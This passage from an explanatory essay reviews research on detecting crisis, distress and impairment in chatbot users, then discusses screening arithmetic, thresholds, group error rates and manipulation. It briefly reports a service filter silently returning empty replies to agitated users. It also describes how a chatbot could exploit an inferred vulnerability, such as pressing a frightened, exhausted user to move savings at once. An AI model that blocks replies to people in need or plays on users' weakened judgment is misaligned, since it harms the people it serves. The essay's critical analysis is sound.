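Detectors perform best when one message states the problem plainly. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools that screen messages for harmful or worrying content: a GPT model given detailed clinical instructions by Verily, a health technology company, and general moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Nearly all the researchers worked for Verily and owned shares in it.

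The study used two sets of messages. Language models wrote the 1,800 messages in the first set, half of which were about crises such as suicide, abuse or psychosis. The second set contained 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, written by people and taken from an NVIDIA dataset. Two clinicians labelled each set.

| Tool | Simulated messages: sensitivity | Simulated messages: specificity | Messages from people: sensitivity | Messages from people: specificity |
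|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The lowest sensitivity in the study is 9.7%, for OpenAI's tool on messages about neglect, but this is a poor basis for criticism because OpenAI did not design the tool to find neglect. It is more worrying that the tool missed about one in three simulated messages about suicide (67.5% sensitivity), since suicide is one of its intended categories.

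The simulated messages were easy for a good detector to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, while the harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results. The two clinicians almost never disagreed, with a kappa of 0.99 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). On the messages from people, the Verily filter's false alarms rose from fewer than 1 to about 14 in every 100 harmless messages. In a service where crises are rare, that increase would greatly raise the share of flags that are false.

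*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task with 600 real Reddit posts, many from forums about depression, self-harm or abuse. Mental health professionals labelled each post with one or more of seven crises, or with none, and recorded whether each crisis was ongoing or past. Models therefore had to identify the type and timing of a crisis as well as detect distress.

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 each matched the professionals' labels exactly on 82% of the posts. The best model with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b, did so on 77%. A majority vote among Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 85%.

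The way the labels were reviewed may have raised the models' scores slightly and is unlikely to have lowered them. A psychologist reviewed 131 of the professionals' labels because they differed from the answers of GPT and Claude, and could then change them. Labels that matched the models' answers did not get the same review, so any mistakes the professionals and the models shared were likely to remain.

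### Hints and longer conversations

In conversation, people often reveal a crisis gradually. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, tested how well models follow this process. They had GPT-5 turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 messages each, such as talks with a friend, a teacher or a doctor. Four mental health professionals labelled the earliest ambiguous sign of a crisis as an "alert" and the point where the specific crisis became clear as a "confirm".

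The models received one user message at a time, along with the conversation so far. Byun and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The detector in the first section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 67%, has an F1 of 73%.

| Model | Right label on the right message | Right label anywhere in the dialogue | Clear disclosures only, anywhere in the dialogue |
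|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.9% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9% | 67.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar dialogues | 51.3% | 68.9% | 76.0% |

The slightly older Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 both had an F1 of 85% on the original Reddit posts. Crises seem to be harder to recognise in a dialogue than in a post, even when somebody discloses them clearly. But the texts, labels and models all differed, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

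Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on individual messages was 88.6%, much higher than its F1 of 56.9%. But at least 84% of the user messages had no crisis label, so a program that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate.

The models had the most trouble with alerts, the early hints of a crisis. Gemini 3 Flash missed 99 of the 237 alerts and named a specific crisis too soon for 58 others. Some of these early answers were good guesses. In one dialogue, a speaker mentioned that her girlfriend had bandaged her cuts, and five of six models labelled this as self-harm before she had said how she got them. The scoring counted their answers as errors, although they were correct about the cause. For a chatbot deciding whether to ask a gentle question, naming the crisis too soon matters much less than missing the hint.

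Other errors involved time. When a speaker said that an ex-partner "was abusing me", all six models treated the abuse as over, but the clinicians judged from the rest of the conversation that it was continuing. All six also missed the significance of a speaker's announcement that they were 100 days clean. Flagging messages more readily is not a solution, because it also produces false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that flagged most readily, flagged 24.5% of the messages with no crisis label.

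The professionals also found these dialogues hard to label. Their agreement (kappa) on crisis-labelled messages ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, far below the 0.99 for Verily's simulated messages. When experts disagree about which message contains the first hint, no model can match all of them. GPT-5 wrote the dialogues, and real people may give different hints.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and, with help from a language model, the criteria for a good reply. Three language models then judged each reply against these criteria. The median of the 25 models tested met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying distress, weighted by importance. The best met 93.3%, while Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%.

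These scores describe replies, so they measure detection only indirectly. A model might recognise distress and respond kindly without naming it. The clinicians disagreed about whether such a reply should pass, so they agreed less about identification than about anything else, giving the same verdict on 75.1% of these criteria. Their agreement was no worse when distress was indirect (79.3%) than when it was explicit (74.0%). Rein and colleagues did not report the models' scores for explicit and indirect distress separately.

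Overall scores, which also cover compassion and practical help, were lower in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%). The longer conversations may have been harder from the start, so the gap doesn't prove that models lose track of distress over time. The researchers tried to test this by having clinicians rate every reply in each conversation, but gave up when the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of about 0.03). Nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages, far fewer than someone might send a chatbot over a long night.

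*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tracks crisis detection over ten turns of conversation, on a ten-point scale. In a scenario about a lonely retiree who grows dependent on a chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth. In another, a person anxious about losing their job began to mention sleeping pills and resignation at turn 8, where GPT-4o scored 6.4 and the newer GPT-5-mini scored 8.6. In a scenario about suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 on the first message, while GPT-4o reached a similar score only around turn 9 or 10, after the user had become fully explicit. These are single scenarios, but they suggest that newer models detect danger earlier.

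A safety filter can also respond to the wrong feature of a message. In Rein and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned an empty reply, apparently because of a filter somewhere in the service. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating user distress, but in only 0.8% of attempts at conversations about planning suicide. The filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger, so angry or frightened users could have received no reply.

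Recognition did not always lead to adequate help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for identifying the crisis, it failed to give at least one of the resources the clinicians wanted. Rein and colleagues point to a similar pattern in VERA-MH, a benchmark that uses a language model to simulate suicidal users. Ten general-purpose models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. Clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so these scores may not carry over exactly to real conversations.

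### When the words contain no hint

Some distress does not show in the text, so even a better model could not detect it from a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examines six real calls between patients and an automated voice agent. Two Gemini 2.5 models tried to detect the moment when human annotators first heard frustration in each call. Each model detected two of the six moments from the transcript alone. From the audio, one detected four and the other three.

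In both cases where the models detected frustration from the text, the patient had expressed it in words, for example by telling the agent that it had misunderstood. In another call, a patient answered "No" to a question about pain and gave the same answer eighteen turns later. The annotators labelled one answer as frustrated and the other as calm. Six calls are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, the example shows a limit for any chatbot that receives only text, since a person could type "OK" in relief or in despair.

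The calls show that a transcript can look calm even when the speaker isn't. But they may not show how much emotion is missing from an ordinary typed conversation, because people may name their feelings more often when they type.

### Does the model agree with the person who wrote the text?

Agreement with clinicians is useful for deciding whether a trained person should look at a conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what the writer felt. In most of these tests, nobody could have checked what the writer felt, because the text did not come from a person in distress.

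| Test | Source of the text | Source of the labels or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, simulated messages | Language models | Two clinicians |
| *CRADLE Bench* | Reddit users | Mental health professionals |
| Byun and colleagues, dialogues | GPT-5, starting from Reddit posts | Mental health professionals |
| *DistressBench* | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | Clinicians, with language models as judges |
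| *Does the Voice Matter?* | Patients on real calls | Annotators who knew the audio |

Messages that clinicians write for an imagined suicidal user show what experts expect distress to look like, which may be clearer or more typical than real distress. The Reddit users and the patients had real feelings, but the labels are other people's impressions of those feelings.

Even when a model agrees closely with clinicians about distress, its agreement with the people who wrote the messages can vary widely. Suppose a model and a clinician give the same yes-or-no answer about distress for 85 of 100 messages, and the clinician agrees with the writers on 75. The model could agree with the writers on as many as 90 messages, if it matched them in all 15 cases where it differed from the clinician, or as few as 60, if the clinician matched them in all 15. Researchers would need the writers' own reports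 to find out where the model falls in this range.

The mindfulness trial described earlier suggests that a language model's scores can differ greatly from people's reported mood, even when human raters largely agree with those scores. The model's scores for the students' messages rose far more than the students' reported mood.

In a better test, people would report how they feel shortly before writing to a chatbot about something they actually need, and would do this on many occasions. The models would rate the distress in each message several times, and the researchers could check whether the ratings rise when a person reports feeling worse. They should report the results separately for messages that mention feelings and messages that don't, since distress is easy to recognise in "I'm terrified". The question about the savings would be a more useful example without the remark about not sleeping.

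In such a study, asking people to rate their feelings could also affect what they write. Someone who has just rated their fear at 8 out of 10 may be more likely to mention it in the next message, which would make the models look better at recognising distress than they are. Asking for the rating afterwards avoids this problem, but by then the chatbot's reply may have changed the person's mood. Researchers could ask half the participants before and half after, and compare the results.

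### Ordinary distress, fatigue and intoxication

The crisis benchmarks cover a small part of what a chatbot would need to detect. The professionals who labelled Byun and colleagues' dialogues looked only for a risk of serious harm and excluded general emotional distress. Under that rule, the correct label for a frightened, sleepless person asking about their savings is "no crisis", so a model with a perfect score would not flag them, even though fear and lack of sleep could affect their decision.

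None of the benchmarks labels a writer as tired or drunk. The closest label is substance misuse, a category in Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages. The Verily filter correctly identified 94% of those messages, but they concern drug or alcohol use as a health crisis. A person can be sober when writing about a drinking problem, or drunk without mentioning alcohol.

*SLIP & ETHICS* (2026), which describes a system of gradual interventions for AI companions, covers one state other than distress: unusually high energy, which can be a sign of mania. The system missed two of the eight days on which a user was in this state, but with so few days, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Larger models did better on single entries, but the author favours looking for patterns across several entries because larger models are slower and more expensive. High energy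 may be especially easy to miss, since a message full of plans and enthusiasm resembles good news.

The scale for rating users' vulnerability in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does not count typos as evidence of distress. This is sensible because typos have many other causes, but spelling mistakes are also one of the few signs of drunkenness that could remain in a finished message. A model that follows the rule strictly may overlook a drunk user who is in a good mood.

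Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model can recognise impairment from text alone. Volunteers would write to a chatbot about a realistic decision when rested and sober, and again after a sleepless night or a measured dose of alcohol. The model would receive only the finished messages, without the time of day, and would have to identify which of each person's two conversations came from the impaired session. Guessing would be right half the time. Half the volunteers should do the impaired session first, because people write less when they repeat a task and a model could otherwise pick out the impaired conversation by its length. Autocorrect should stay on, as it does on most people's phones.

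## What happens when a detector screens millions of conversations?

When a detector screens everyone who uses a popular chatbot, most of its flags for a rare state will be false, even if it seldom makes mistakes. A detector for a common state such as tiredness can be much less accurate and still be right about a larger share of the people it flags.

### How common distress is among chatbot users

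The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no newer estimate.

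These figures are based on what people wrote, so they leave out anyone who was in danger and didn't mention it. OpenAI warns that they are also sensitive to small measurement errors. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and wrongly counting one in every 1,000 unaffected users would add almost 1,000 more. The post doesn't give the error rates behind the estimate, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

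OpenAI gives no figures for tiredness, drunkenness or ordinary worry. The person asking about their savings at 3 a.m. would probably not appear in any of its categories.

### A rare state and a common one

This table applies three imaginary detectors to a million users. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate, and the 20% for tiredness is invented. The tiredness detector is about as accurate as Acien and colleagues' typing detector was with people woken from deep sleep.

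| | Suicidal planning or intent | The same, with fewer false alarms | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the state | 1,500 | 1,500 | 200,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% | 70% |
| True flags | 1,350 | 1,350 | 140,000 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 | 240,000 |
| People missed | 150 | 150 | 60,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% | 37% |

The first detector wrongly flags only 1 in 100 unaffected users, but there are 998,500 of them, so its false flags outnumber its true ones by about seven to one. Improving its sensitivity would hardly change this. Even if it flagged all 1,500 affected users, only 13% of its flags would be correct.

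The positive likelihood ratio makes such comparisons easier. It is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 90% / 1% = 90. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is in the state by this ratio. Here it raises the odds from about 1 to 666 to about 90 to 666, a probability of 12%, as in the table. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be about 666. With a sensitivity of 90%, that requires a specificity of about 99.86%.

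A developer can honestly report a much better figure by using a test set in which half the examples are crises, like the simulated messages used to test the Verily filter. On such a set, 99% of the first detector's flags would be correct. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in clinical research in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Studies that compare equal numbers of cases and non-cases, they write, can produce high predictive values that would not hold in practice.

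The result also depends on whether the service counts people or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the first detector were equally accurate on single messages, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

### Screening the same person again and again

A chatbot can assess its users in every conversation. A detector with 99% specificity would falsely flag an unaffected person in 1% of conversations. If the errors are independent, it would flag about 26% of unaffected people at least once in 30 conversations (1 − 0.99^30). At 30 conversations a month, it would flag about 97% of them within a year. To keep the monthly figure down to 1%, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 3,000 conversations.

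The tiredness detector would do far worse. With a specificity of 70%, if people were alert in all of five conversations, it would still flag 83% of them at least once.

A detector's errors about the same person are unlikely to be independent, because people keep their habits. A novelist who writes about death will probably set off the same false alarm every week. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model whose flags mostly repeated from month to month. Each month it flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people receiving treatment for opioid dependence in New South Wales, but only about 450 of those flagged were new. If the model had flagged people at random, about 4,200 would have been new. It relied heavily on hospital visits and overdoses over the previous months, which change slowly. Flags for passing states should change more, but a detector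 could still make the same mistake about the same person.

When false flags fall repeatedly on the same people, fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the effect on each of them is worse. At 99% specificity, a million unaffected users with 30 conversations each would receive about 300,000 false flags. If the errors were independent, about 260,000 people would be flagged at least once. At the opposite extreme, the same 10,000 people would be flagged in every conversation.

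A service could wait for a second flag before acting. If errors were independent, this would reduce the share of unaffected people it acted on in a month from 26% to under 4%. But it would ignore someone who had one bad night that month and was flagged only once. OpenAI's 2026 post describes another approach, in which a model writes short notes about serious safety concerns that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's tests. They may help ChatGPT understand an ambiguous request, but a mistaken note could make a second false alarm more likely.

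### What medicine has learned about screening

In a 1968 World Health Organization report, Wilson and Jungner listed ten criteria for deciding when to screen a population for disease. An accurate test is only one of them. The condition should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage and an accepted treatment, and people should find the test acceptable. There should be an agreed policy on whom to treat, and facilities for diagnosis and treatment must be available.

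A large chat service would struggle to meet the last requirement. At a service with 800 million weekly users, the first detector would produce about 9 million flags a week. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the messages. Screening for tiredness fails a different requirement, because there is no agreement on what a chatbot should do about a tired user.

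Psychiatrists have for years debated a similar problem with models that use health records to predict who will attempt suicide. Predicting an attempt differs from detecting a present state, because someone can be suicidal today and never make an attempt, but the arithmetic is the same. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide. The reviewers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

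Critics replied that a low predictive value can be acceptable if the outcome is terrible and the response is cheap and effective. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues tested this argument by simulating American patients. They considered two responses to a flag and counted a response as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

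| | Safety planning and follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Predictive value needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |

A predictive value of 0.8% means that 124 of every 125 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide. The calculation includes the cost of assessing them, but not any distress, stigma or loss of trust from a false alarm. Those harms could matter a great deal when a chatbot has inferred the risk from a private conversation.

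Spittal and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion from 53 studies of machine learning models. Across their analyses, sensitivity was between 45% and 82% and specificity between 91% and 95%, which they judged too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. They disagree with Ross and colleagues more about how accurate a model must be than about how accurate the models are. In the population that Ross and colleagues simulated, a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than those Spittal and colleagues found, would have a predictive value of about 1.7%, which is enough for the phone calls and roughly enough for the therapy.

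Spittal and colleagues recommend a proper assessment and follow-up care for every patient a hospital has treated for self-harm. This makes sense because about 16% of these patients harm themselves again within a year. Unlike a hospital, a chat service cannot arrange a clinical interview for every user.

Crisis lines use detection only to decide whom to answer first. Ammerman and colleagues borrowed their word list from one such system, which had a sensitivity of 98% and a predictive value of 66%. A false alarm there moves someone up the queue, but the others still get an answer. The predictive value would fall sharply where crises are rarer. Assuming, for illustration, that a quarter of the messages in the original test were crises, the same list would be right about fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT users it flagged.

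### Does screening improve outcomes?

The evidence that screening itself helps is much weaker than the evidence for treatment. Ross and colleagues based their estimates of benefit on meta-analyses of randomised trials, nine for follow-up contact and ten for therapy. Those trials show that some responses reduce suicide attempts among people already known to be at risk, but not that screening a whole population would find the right people or lead them to accept help.

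Official advice reflects this uncertainty. As Spittal and colleagues note, the US Preventive Services Task Force has not recommended that primary care doctors screen their patients for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits American health organisations, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The difference is reasonable because a larger share of behavioural health patients are at risk, and they are already in contact with someone who can treat them.

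For chatbots, the available figures mostly describe what the software did. OpenAI reports that a model update cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%, but this doesn't show whether users were safer. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the company's claim that nearly half of teenagers reminded to take a break stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

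A randomised trial would show whether screening reduces suicide attempts, but it would have to be enormous. In one of Ross and colleagues' scenarios, screening followed by phone calls reduced suicide attempts from about 174 to 168 per 100,000 people a year. A trial would need roughly 7.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. ChatGPT has enough users, but chat services do not normally learn which users attempt suicide. Smaller trials could measure whether people contacted a helpline, or whether they still agreed with a financial decision a week later.

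### Asking before acting

Medical screening often has two stages, with a cheap test for everyone and a better one for those who test positive. A chatbot's second stage can be a question. Suppose it asks all 11,335 people flagged by the first detector whether they are thinking of killing themselves. If 80% of those in the state and 5% of the others give an answer that confirms the flag, 1,080 true flags and 499 false ones remain. The predictive value rises from 12% to 68%. But the second stage misses 270 people whom the first had correctly flagged, so the two stages together catch 72% of those in the state.

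This works only if the answer adds new information. In an example from OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked a model to rewrite a message to someone else, and the model flagged possible distress because the message mentioned the user's distress. Asking the user directly could establish whether they felt that way, while a second model reading the same message might repeat the first one's error.

Evidence suggests that asking patients questions improves prediction. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) compared ways of predicting attempts by emergency department patients. Models based on patients' own answers had an AUC of 0.76 for the following month, compared with 0.71 for models based on health records. Among the quarter of patients whom the best one-month model rated at highest risk, 30.7% made an attempt within a month. That is far above the figures from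 the general population, mainly because these patients were already at much greater risk.

Asking people how they are is less useful for detecting impaired judgment, because they may not notice it in themselves. It would be better to ask the person moving their savings what they expect to lose if they withdraw the money tonight.

The VERA-MH benchmark builds a second stage into its scoring, in which a chatbot should ask at least one clear, direct question when a user may be at risk (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). Missing a risk is rated as having high potential for harm, and flagging one that isn't there as having low potential. Repeating safety questions without good reason also lowers the score.

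According to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI may notify parents when its system, and then trained reviewers, detect possible signs of serious self-harm. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it also delays alerts and creates more chances to miss a real crisis.

Tests of these alerts in 2026 suggest that misses can be a serious problem. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute describes explicit conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these conversations led to an alert. Overall, the testing produced two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That ratio doesn't measure sensitivity, because several prompts can belong to one conversation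 and a single alert could cover them all.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced one. If the system waits for evidence to build up, it will raise fewer false alarms but may respond too late to a sudden crisis.

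### Choosing a threshold

OpenAI faced the trade-off between misses and false alarms when it found that some harmful content had got past its filters. *Helping people when they need it most* says that the classifier had usually underestimated the content's severity and that the company was adjusting the thresholds.

Two studies of patients in mental health care show the trade-off between catching more suicide attempts and raising fewer false alarms. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts, and 5.4% of the flagged patients made an attempt within 90 days. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, flagging the top 1% caught 18% of attempts, and 11% of the flags were correct. The models differed, so the cut-off may not explain all of the difference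 in results.

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who is in the state, H the harm of responding to someone who isn't, and p the probability that the person is in the state. Responding does more good than harm on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

Suppose the gentle response is one kind question, which causes an unaffected person 1 unit of annoyance and gives a suicidal person 200 units of benefit. The chatbot should then ask if the probability that the user is suicidal is above 1 / 201, or about 0.5%. A user flagged by the first detector has a 12% probability of being suicidal, so the chatbot should ask. Across a million users, asking everyone flagged would produce 1,350 × 200 = 270,000 units of benefit and 9,985 units of harm.

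A chatbot might respond intrusively by contacting a relative without the user's consent. This could save a life, so suppose the benefit is 400 units. It could also reveal a secret, start a family conflict or teach the user never to confide in a chatbot again, so suppose the harm is 200. The threshold is now 200 / 600, or 33%. Acting on the first detector's flags alone would bring 540,000 units of benefit and almost 2 million units of harm. If the chatbot contacted a relative only after the user's answer confirmed the flag, the probability that the flag was correct would be 68%. The benefit would be 432,000 units and the harm about 100,000.

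The units are invented, and people will disagree about them. A teenager with a violent father, for example, would put the harm of a call home far above 200. But a company has to state its assumptions to do the calculation, and the results show why it should not use one threshold for every response.

Sometimes the detector makes no difference to the decision. In the tiredness example, 37% of flagged users and 10% of unflagged users are tired. If stating the withdrawal penalty clearly is worthwhile even at a 5% probability of tiredness, the chatbot should do it for everyone. If refusing to discuss the transfer until morning is worthwhile only above 50%, the chatbot should not refuse anyone based on this detector. The flag is useful only for responses that become worthwhile at a probability between 10% and 37%.

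### Unequal error rates

A detector's specificity can differ greatly between groups even when it averages 99%. In this invented example, one user in ten belongs to a group whose writing the detector often misclassifies. Both groups have the same rate of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%), and the detector's sensitivity is 90% in both.

| | The misread 10% of users | The other 90% |
|---|---|---|
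| Specificity | 95% | 99.4% |
| False flags among a million users in total | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 3% | 20% |
| Unaffected people flagged at least once in 30 conversations | 79% | 15% |

The overall figures match those of the first detector, but a member of the smaller group is nine times as likely to be falsely flagged in any given conversation. If the response to a flag is intrusive, that group bears half of the harm from false alarms.

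A detector could wrongly flag people who write in a second language, people who type slowly because of a tremor, or teenagers who joke about wanting to die. Speakers of a dialect may express mild annoyance with a phrase that sounds desperate to an outsider. A detector trained on standard English may also miss distress expressed in another community's idioms.

Age can affect a model's errors. Two South Korean models in Spittal and colleagues' review used similar methods to predict suicide from health data. The model for the general population had a sensitivity of 65.7% and a specificity of 78.8%, while the one for people aged 65 and over had 60.0% and 82.2%. By these figures, the second model missed a larger share of the people at risk and falsely flagged a smaller share of the others. But each study included only about 100 suicides and the data differed, so this is weak evidence of an effect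 of age.

Screening teenagers for distress can also involve detecting their age, which adds another source of error. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT turns on teen mode when users give an age under 18 or when the system judges that they may be under 18. If a 15-year-old claims to be 20 and the system also judges them to be an adult, their parents would not get an alert, even if the system correctly detected distress.

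Even if a detector is equally sensitive and specific for every group, its flags will be right less often in groups where the state is rarer. About one in eight American adolescents and young adults ask chatbots for mental health advice, most commonly at ages 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Asking for advice does not mean someone is in crisis, but the age pattern suggests that distress in conversations could also vary with age. If 0.30% of one age group and 0.15% of another were in the state, the first detector's flags would be right 21% of the time in one group and 12% in the other. If a service adjusted its thresholds to equalise these figures, sensitivity or specificity would differ between the groups.

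Measuring differences in error rates between groups takes a lot of data. OpenAI's 2025 post gives figures for all users together, with no breakdown by language, age or disability. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 67,000 users from one group to include 100 people in the state. Even then, if the measured sensitivity were 90%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The people who label the conversations also need to know how the group writes. If they misread a dialect in the same way as the detector, the measured error rates will look equal across groups even though the real ones differ.

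## When does adapting to a vulnerable user protect them, and when does it exploit them?

A chatbot that adapts to a user's state protects them when the change makes harmful influence less likely, and exploits them when it uses their weakened judgment to serve someone else's interests.

Suppose a chatbot correctly infers that someone asking about their savings at 3 a.m. is frightened and exhausted. It could answer the question, state the withdrawal penalty and add that the decision can probably wait until morning. Or it could say that a better rate ends at dawn and offer to open the new account now. Both replies use the same inference, so a better detector helps both honest and dishonest operators.

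The advice alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is protecting a vulnerable user or exploiting them. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer to "sleep on it" before moving their savings elsewhere, that may be a sales tactic, because the bank keeps the deposit while the customer hesitates. Urging someone to act at once can protect them, for example if a fraudster has just obtained their password.

### Accounts of exploitation and manipulation

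The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in the 1980s that people are vulnerable to someone in particular, whose choices can damage their interests. He held that this person has a duty to protect them, and that exploitation means violating this duty by taking unfair advantage. For example, hard bargaining that is fair between two alert traders becomes unfair when one of them is drunk.

The technology law paper *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) describes a view of vulnerability that, like Consumer Scotland's, allows for change over time, but also stresses people's relationships with others. On this view, a chatbot's operator can add to a user's vulnerability, for instance by encouraging them to rely on the chatbot instead of calling a friend.

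Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than the loss of money. On this view, a frightened customer who was secretly steered into a decent account at a fair price would still have grounds for complaint.

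*Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* defines targeted manipulation more narrowly than Susser and colleagues do, requiring that the influence steer the person towards the manipulator's interests. A chatbot that secretly plays on a user's fear to get them to see a doctor meets Susser and colleagues' definition, but it meets the narrower one only if the operator benefits.

Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) starts from the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who in 1999 used "market manipulation" to describe how companies exploit consumers' mental limitations. The standard example is a price of $9.99, which people read as closer to $9 than to $10. That trick is the same for every shopper, but *Digital Market Manipulation* notes that companies now study consumers closely, personalise what each one sees, and can reach them at any time and place instead of waiting for them to come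 to the shop. A seller can therefore choose to approach customers when they are most vulnerable.

In a published response, Vladeck accepts Calo's description of the power of digital marketing. But he thinks that some factors may reduce the risks, and that Calo may underestimate what regulators can do with their existing powers.

An advertiser can target people when they may be feeling bad without detecting how any individual feels. Tseng (2025) recounts in *Making Vulnerability* that the marketing firm PHD claimed in 2013 that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and gave advertisers advice based on this. An advertiser who followed such advice would only need to know the day and time. The ads would also reach many women who felt fine, but that costs the advertiser little.

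The threshold formula from the previous section shows why sellers can tolerate so many errors. Suppose an urgent sales message earns £1 more on average when it reaches a tired person, and costs the seller 1p in annoyance when it reaches anyone else. Sending it is profitable whenever the chance that the recipient is tired is above about 1%. Even the unflagged users in the earlier tiredness example were more likely than that to be tired, so this seller would message everyone. Refusing to discuss a transfer until morning, by contrast, required a probability above 50%. A detector too poor to justify a strong protective measure may therefore be more than good enough for exploitation.

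### Facebook and teenagers' moods

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a 23-page internal Facebook document. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), Facebook confirmed the document was real. It allegedly outlined how advertisers could target users as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017) reports that two Australian executives wrote the document, and that it covered how to tell from posts, comments and interactions when people felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless".

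In its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the premise of the article misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that it had never used the analysis to target ads, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review process.

The allegation and the reply are partly compatible, because an analyst could study teenagers' moods to impress an advertiser without the company ever selling ads based on those moods. The reply refers to research "subsequently shared with an advertiser", while RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) reports a spokeswoman's denial that advertisers were receiving the information. Both statements could be true if she meant a continuing supply of data about users' moods and the reply referred to a single presentation.

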